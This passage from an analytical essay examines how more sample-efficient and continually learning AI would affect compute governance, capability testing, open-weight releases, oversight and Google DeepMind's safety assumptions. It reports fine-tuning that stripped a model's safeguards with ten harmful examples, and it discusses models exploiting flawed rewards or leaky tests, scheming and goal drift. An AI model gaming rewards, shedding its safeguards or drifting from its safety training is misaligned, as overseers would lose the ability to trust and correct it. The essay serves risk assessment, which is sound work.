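In practice the delay could be longer, because leading companies increase their spending and keep their methods secret, or shorter, because companies publish model weights and spies steal them. Pilz and colleagues suggest using the delay to build defences with the leader's better models, such as tools that find security flaws before attackers do. This works less well where attack is easier than defence. Their example is biotechnology, where even an excellent model of proteins may not easily find a cure for a toxin that someone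 designed with a weaker model.

The leader's advantage also shrinks if performance has a ceiling, because the others can catch up. But small gains near the ceiling of a test can still make a system much more useful. Tucker and colleagues point out that a system with 99% accuracy completes 99 tasks on average before its first error, while one with 99.9% accuracy completes 999.

Byrnes thinks the number of capable developers would jump from a handful to tens of thousands. He therefore expects little from regulation of large data centres, and doubts that any government would stop researchers from experimenting with small models and publishing the results. The critic who expects training to take at least 1,000 times more computation than a consumer processor can supply thinks compute governance will probably survive.

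The two positions differ less in practice than they seem to. The critic's minimum, a thousand times Byrnes's figure, is 2 × 10²⁵ operations, about what OpenAI used for GPT-4. That is twice the EU's threshold and a fifth of California's. GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million to train, and hardware and algorithms have improved since. At that scale, individuals couldn't train such an AI, but many companies and most governments could. Compute governance would still work only if regulators kept their thresholds low and monitored far more than five companies.

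The critic is also less confident about how much computing power it takes to run a model than about how much it takes to train one. A trained human-level AI might run on a consumer processor, although it probably couldn't learn much more there. In that case, protecting the weights of trained models would matter as much as controlling who trains them.

If training needed fewer samples but just as much computation, capabilities would spread to people who have little data rather than to people who have little computation. A university laboratory, for example, might be able to run 100 experiments to train a system but not 10,000. Tucker and colleagues expect gains in sample efficiency to open up fields where data is scarce or expensive, such as medicine and robotics. More people could then build useful systems, and some could build harmful ones, but they would still need the computation.

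### Tests that go out of date

Developers usually test a model for dangerous capabilities before they release it. The results stay informative because the weights no longer change, though users may find better prompts or connect the model to new tools. But a system that learns while in use can acquire an ability after it has passed the test, as Byrnes points out, by figuring out something it didn't understand at the time.

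How quickly a test goes out of date depends on sample efficiency. In Gou and colleagues' text games, a test before the first attempt would have missed most of what the model could do after 20. If a dangerous skill takes 100,000 attempts to learn and an agent makes 100 relevant attempts a day in its work, the agent would take 1,000 days to learn it.

| Attempts needed | One agent learning alone | 1,000 agents that share what they learn |
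|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 2.7 years | 1 day |
| 1,000 | 10 days | 14 minutes |

An annual test might be enough for the agent in the top left corner but would be useless for the group in the bottom right. The arithmetic depends on agents sharing lessons instantly and without loss, which no current system can do.

Continual learning also undermines one of the usual arguments for a model's safety, that it couldn't cause severe harm even if it tried. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind's paper on its safety plans, calls this an inability case. If a model keeps learning, its developer would have to prove both that it can't cause such harm now and that it won't learn to. Continual learning is less of a problem for the argument that supervision would let the developer notice and stop harmful behavior. That can remain true as the model's abilities grow, provided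 that the monitoring improves too.

Assessors could measure how fast a system learns by teaching it a harmless skill about as hard as the dangerous one and counting the attempts it needs. They could then repeat the main tests after a fixed amount of learning instead of at fixed dates. A developer could also keep new lessons out of customers' copies until it has tested a version that includes them all. That would be much harder if each customer's copy learned separately, because nobody could fully test a million different systems.

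European rules could probably accommodate such changes. As of October 2026, the Commission had not requested formal technical standards for general-purpose models and was pointing companies to a code of practice instead, as European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) explains. Regulators can therefore still include repeated testing in the first standards.

Learning during use has safety benefits too. A developer could use a few examples to correct a newly discovered fault within hours, instead of waiting for the next model. DeepMind's researchers list training after release as one technique that could make models behave well in unfamiliar situations.

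Models with published weights pose a harder problem, because they can't be recalled and anyone can train them further. Tucker and colleagues describe deepfakes as a case in which the danger comes from data efficiency. A system that needed thousands of hours of video of each victim would do little damage, but by 2019 one system needed only 32 frames.

A few examples can already be enough to remove a language model's safeguards. In 2023, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples for less than $0.20, and it then complied with most harmful requests. But this only unlocked abilities the model already had. Teaching a model a new skill is much harder. Even Experience Distillation brought only a small improvement on programming tasks that the trained model had not practised.

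If reinforcement learning becomes far more sample-efficient, a few dozen records of a harmful procedure might be enough to teach it to a model, instead of the thousands needed today, which don't exist. An assessment of an open release would then have to consider what people could teach the model over the following years, with better learning methods than those available at release. This is probably the clearest case in which better sample efficiency raises the risk even if it saves no computation, since fine-tuning takes so little.

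### Better oversight and faster exploitation

To align a model, developers need a way to tell it which behavior is good. Careful human judgement is among the most expensive kinds of data, so methods that need less of it should help, as Tucker and colleagues argued in 2020. If 20,000 labels can achieve the same result as 200,000, as in Asghari and colleagues' experiment with simulated raters, a company can spend ten times as much on each label for the same total. It could replace a quick opinion from a crowd worker with an hour of an expert's time.

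Asghari and colleagues also suggest combining their method with help from AI. When answers become too complex for people to compare directly, a person could check an AI's explanation of why one is better. DeepMind's plan relies heavily on such help, and its researchers expect this oversight to be expensive. They propose having models estimate their own uncertainty so that developers can focus oversight on the most informative cases. A method that learns more from each judgement would make the plan less expensive.

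Smaller data sets contain fewer unusual cases, and Tucker and colleagues warn that developers may release systems that have never encountered any. If the model behaves badly on one request in 50,000, a random set of 200,000 requests would contain about four such cases, while a set of 20,000 would have only a 33% chance of containing any. Asghari and colleagues' method wouldn't solve this problem, because it chooses which pair of answers to show the rater but not which requests to ask about. Their final test, on 1,000 requests, would have a 2% chance of including such a case. Developers can compensate by adding rare situations on purpose, but only those they think of.

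A flawed reward is a more serious concern. A learner that needs fewer samples to find a good strategy may also need fewer to find a way of cheating. Direct comparisons of fast and slow learners on the same flawed reward would be the best evidence. In their absence, the best guide is a 2022 experiment by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton. They used one reward model in place of human judgement, trained a second to imitate it, and then trained language models to please the imitation. The true score rose at first and later fell, roughly following

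R(d) = d (α − β log d)

where d measures how far training has moved the model from its starting point, and α and β are fitted constants. The peak comes at d = e^(α/β − 1). Beyond it, the model gains mainly by exploiting the imitation's mistakes.

Suppose a better method moves the model the same distance with a tenth of the episodes. If the formula still holds, the peak is just as high but comes ten times sooner. When the peak came after 10,000 episodes, a developer who checked the model by hand every 1,000 had ten chances to notice that something was going wrong. With the new method, the model reaches the peak by the first check and may be far past it by the second. Scheduling checks by how much the model has changed, rather than by the number of episodes, would fix this.

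In the experiment, reward models trained on more data also gave a higher true score, so cheaper labels would help here too. Asghari and colleagues' exploration method might even find some of the flaws, since it requests labels for answers on which its 100 estimates disagree, but it would miss any flaw that all the estimates share. Better labels don't improve programmed rewards, so a fast learner could still exploit a leaky test suite. DeepMind's researchers note that limiting exploration can keep a model from discovering such tricks, but also from finding useful creative solutions.

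The effect on risk depends on which kind of efficiency improves. Alignment becomes easier if models make better use of human judgement, whereas better use of automatic rewards mostly makes them more capable, including at cheating. A general learning method would do both, and developers are likely to use it first where rewards are easiest to obtain.

A new kind of AI might also be harder to align for reasons unrelated to speed. Byrnes expects brain-like AI to be much more prone to scheming than language models. He also doubts that it could help with alignment research in time, because once it was good enough to help, inventing superintelligence would be easier for it than alignment research. His critic agrees that a system that plans inside a world model would have different safety properties and deserves more study. One possible safeguard is to train the world model only to predict and keep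 it separate from the part of the system that pursues rewards.

### What Google DeepMind's plan takes for granted

DeepMind's paper explicitly assumes, among other things, that the current paradigm will continue for the foreseeable future. DeepMind's researchers write that a change of paradigm would force them to "fundamentally reconsider" their approach. They expect the current paradigm to last because companies have invested heavily in it and it has no close competitor that they know of.

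Their definition of the paradigm is very broad, though. It covers systems that use large amounts of computation and data for learning and search, and better algorithms to do this more efficiently. Their examples of a real break are systems that hardly learn at all and computer copies of human minds. By this definition, a language model that learned from a hundredth of the episodes would still belong to the current paradigm, and Oak Lab's agents probably would too. Byrnes's brain-like AI would fit the definition in its use of learning but not in the amount of computation it needs. The assumption could therefore remain true through a change in learning methods that undermined several other assumptions.

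One of DeepMind's assumptions is approximate continuity, which means that general capabilities rise fairly smoothly as computation, research effort and data increase. This lets DeepMind prepare for foreseeable models instead of arbitrarily powerful ones. The plan can tolerate sudden gains if they are not too large, frequent or general. Very rapid progress caused by many automated researchers would also fit the assumption, because research effort would have increased too.

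A sudden gain in sample efficiency could violate the condition about generality. If many skills with slow feedback became learnable at once, capabilities would jump broadly without a matching increase in effort. DeepMind's researchers argue for continuity on the grounds that large jumps are rare in other technologies, but that is only weak evidence against a tenfold gain.

The plan also assumes that dangerous capabilities will first appear in leading models from large developers. The researchers acknowledge that this may not remain true. Their safeguards against misuse restrict access to a model, which achieves nothing if the people denied access can train their own.

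Risk assessments would most need to revisit their assumption about what the paper calls goal drift. A model that learns enough while working might change its abilities and aims so much that its safety training no longer holds. The researchers decided in 2025 not to address this directly, for three reasons. An earlier forecast was that AI would lag far behind people at learning new tasks quickly. The ARC-AGI benchmark, built to test that skill, was still easy for people and hard for AI. And transformers give up some capacity for long chains of dependent steps in exchange for faster training.

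The first two reasons are now much weaker. Leading models learn the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 in about as few actions as people do. These games are small, and nothing suggests that playing them changes a model's goals. But the researchers recommended watching this ability to notice when the risk becomes more plausible, and by that standard it has.

Anthropic has a different kind of threshold, which applies when AI speeds up AI progress by a certain amount. In an amended securities filing in November 2026, the company said it had met the threshold based on what it expected from future models, not what it had observed from current ones. A rule that can be triggered by expectations suits sudden gains better than one that requires measurements, which may come too late. But it is harder for outsiders to check. Because the threshold concerns progress that AI accelerates, a new learning method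 that people discovered might not trigger it, however large the gain.

### A made-up estimate

A simple calculation shows how much these questions matter for the overall chance of fast capability gains, which here means a fast takeoff. All the numbers are invented. Let s be the chance of a paradigm shift in sample efficiency over some period, f the chance of fast gains if the shift happens, and g the chance of fast gains if it doesn't. The total is

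s × f + (1 − s) × g

With s = 20%, f = 50% and g = 10%, the total is 10% + 8% = 18%. More than half of that comes from the shift, so if these numbers were right, an assessment that ignored the possibility would be badly wrong.

| Chance of a shift (s) | Fast gains given a shift (f) | Fast gains without one (g) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50% | 10% | 18% |
| 50% | 50% | 10% | 30% |
| 20% | 20% | 10% | 12% |
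| 20% | 50% | 30% | 34% |

Starting from the first row, adding ten percentage points to s raises the total by four points, adding ten to f raises it by two, and adding ten to g raises it by eight. The total is most sensitive to g because a shift is unlikely in this example. People who think that automated research with today's methods could bring fast gains on its own should therefore worry less about estimating s precisely. To avoid counting the same event twice, they should count fast gains that follow from a new learning method under the shift, even if automated researchers found the method.

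Different evidence bears on each number.

| Number | Signs that should raise it | Signs that should lower it |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a shift | Several groups save tenfold on episodes in tasks that neither method has practised, and the saving holds in much larger models | The savings shrink on new tasks or at larger scale, and automated searches keep finding only small improvements |
| Fast gains given a shift | The method also saves computation, works on existing models, and succeeds where results take weeks | The method needs far more computation, or progress has to wait for experiments and customers |
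| Fast gains without a shift | AI speeds up AI research more each year, including on work that is hard to score | METR's next estimates fall, or the gains stay within programming and mathematics |

How far a sign should move a number depends on how often it would appear by mistake. Suppose that a well-tested tenfold saving would become public in 60% of the cases in which a shift is coming, and in 10% of the cases in which it isn't. Seeing one would then raise the chance of a shift from 20% to 60%:

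(0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.6

With f and g unchanged, the chance of fast gains would rise from 18% to 34%.

The absence of such a result is also evidence, but its strength depends on how openly companies work. On the same assumptions, a period without one lowers the chance of a shift from 20% to 10%. If companies kept most of their methods secret, so that only 20% of coming shifts produced a public sign, the same absence would lower the chance only to about 18%.
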